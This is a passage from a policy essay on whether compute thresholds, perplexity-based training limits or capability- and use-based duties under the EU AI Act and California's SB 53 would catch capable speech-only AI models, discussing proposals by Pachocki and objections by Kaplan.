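This gap is probably small for now. Sound alone seems able to teach only a fairly narrow model of how things ring, flow and break, and such a model poses few of the dangers that the Act's heavier duties address. Most collections of everyday sound also contain people talking, so a network trained on unfiltered recordings would generate at least some speech. That would meet the language condition even if the sentences made little sense.

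### Compute is an unreliable guide for text models too

Recent Claude models also give reason to doubt compute thresholds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that Anthropic staff confirmed the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

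If so, some of the most capable text models fall below California's compute threshold for "frontier" models. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A company with even one model above the threshold also has duties under SB 53. But backslashN's broader worry is reasonable. Plans for international agreements often assume that regulators can find dangerous projects by monitoring large computing clusters, and each gain in efficiency lets a smaller, unmonitored cluster do the same work.

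A lower threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover many harmless models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve. The efficiency of speech models has changed by orders of magnitude in two years, so any fixed threshold for them is likely to go out of date even faster.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

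In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the intelligence in today's models comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes that developers measure how well the model predicts instead of how much compute its training used. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average loss per token on material the model has not seen.

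*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, 0.70 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

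This quantity doesn't exist for a model that has never seen text, because the model has no way to assign a probability to a written token. An evaluator could add a text output with random weights, but the model would do no better than guessing, which gives a log-perplexity of 11.5 with 100,000 possible tokens. The model would therefore look as far from the danger zone as possible, whatever it knew. Training the text output first would give a better figure, but the result would depend on how much text the evaluator used.

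OpenAI's choice of test material makes the problem worse. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published on the website of the evaluation group METR, explains that OpenAI measures its models on code from its own software. The loss on this code has recently fallen about seven times faster per year than from 2022 to 2025, so it clearly reflects something important about text models. But people almost never read code aloud, so a model trained on speech could know a great deal about kitchens, ferries and human weaknesses and still be unable to predict code.

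The obvious alternative is to measure how well the model predicts speech, but that requires choosing a unit over which to average the loss. This is a problem even for text models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 7 on a sentence. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, although neither predicts the sentence better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this for text.

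For speech, the equivalent would be dividing by seconds, but the total would depend on how much acoustic detail the model has to predict. Kamper's small models used about 30 bits to encode a second of speech as words or phones, while Volhejn's waveforms take up 128,000 bits a second before any compression. A model that became twice as good at predicting what people say would save about 15 bits a second, which could easily be too small to notice next to the bits needed for breath and background noise.

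SODA, which learned from both speech and transcripts, gives some idea of how informative an audio loss would be. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* reports that, across 64 models, the loss closely tracked transcription accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.4, scores on spoken grammar only rose from 49.3% to 50.0%, and scores on everyday scenes stayed flat for most of that range before rising from 25% to 32%. A regulator watching only the loss could not have predicted when scores on everyday scenes would start to rise.

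A better measure might be how much the beginning of a story lowers the model's loss on the end, calculated with the same subtraction as in the tests with spoken questions. Much of the loss from breath and noise would cancel out. Using a different voice for the beginning would keep the model from lowering its loss just by matching the speaker. Nobody has tested whether such a score tracks broad knowledge closely enough to serve as a limit.

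### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki's proposal by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he argues that it leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure ignores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the published curves can be compared.

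There is some evidence of how much the measure leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with a fixed perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If the same applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would apply, particularly if a cap made every company concentrate on other methods.

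Both objections apply to speech. Training a speech-only model to hold conversations could make it far more useful, and more persuasive, without improving its prediction of raw recordings. An obvious way around a limit on text prediction would be to train on speech instead. Few companies would be tempted at present, because this would be expensive and produce a worse model.

Loss still has one advantage over compute, in that it reflects gains in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. The advantage would be especially large for speech, where better units can save orders of magnitude of compute, if researchers could agree on what to measure.

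### Duties that depend on capability or use

Laws can also attach duties to what a model does. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This would cover an efficient speech-only model that turned out to be very capable, but not one with broad, mediocre knowledge. Leaving out the latter is sensible if equally capable text models are already public.

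Someone has to find the ability, though, and today's evaluations could overlook it in a model that cannot read. The procedure for contesting a classification could make this worse. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs may argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models and submit benchmark results as evidence. A speech-only model would do badly on almost every standard benchmark because it couldn't take the test. An attentive official could catch the mistake, since the burden of proof is on the provider and the Commission strongly advises providers to describe their model's input and output modalities.

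Regulators can apply rules based on how a model is used without knowing what it has learned. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers to mark synthetic audio as artificially generated, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Such rules suit voice cloning and automated sales calls, where the harm comes from a particular application. They are much less useful for a model whose developer publishes the weights before anyone has built a product.

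Compute thresholds work best as a trigger for closer examination. They are easy to apply, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, which can be before training ends. For speech-only models, the most useful addition would be a requirement to test them in a form they can process, using spoken questions or comparisons of probabilities. Since no known speech-only model is close to 10²⁵ FLOPs, this requirement would need a lower threshold to have any effect soon. A plausible choice is 10²³ FLOPs, because providers already have to calculate whether their models have crossed it.
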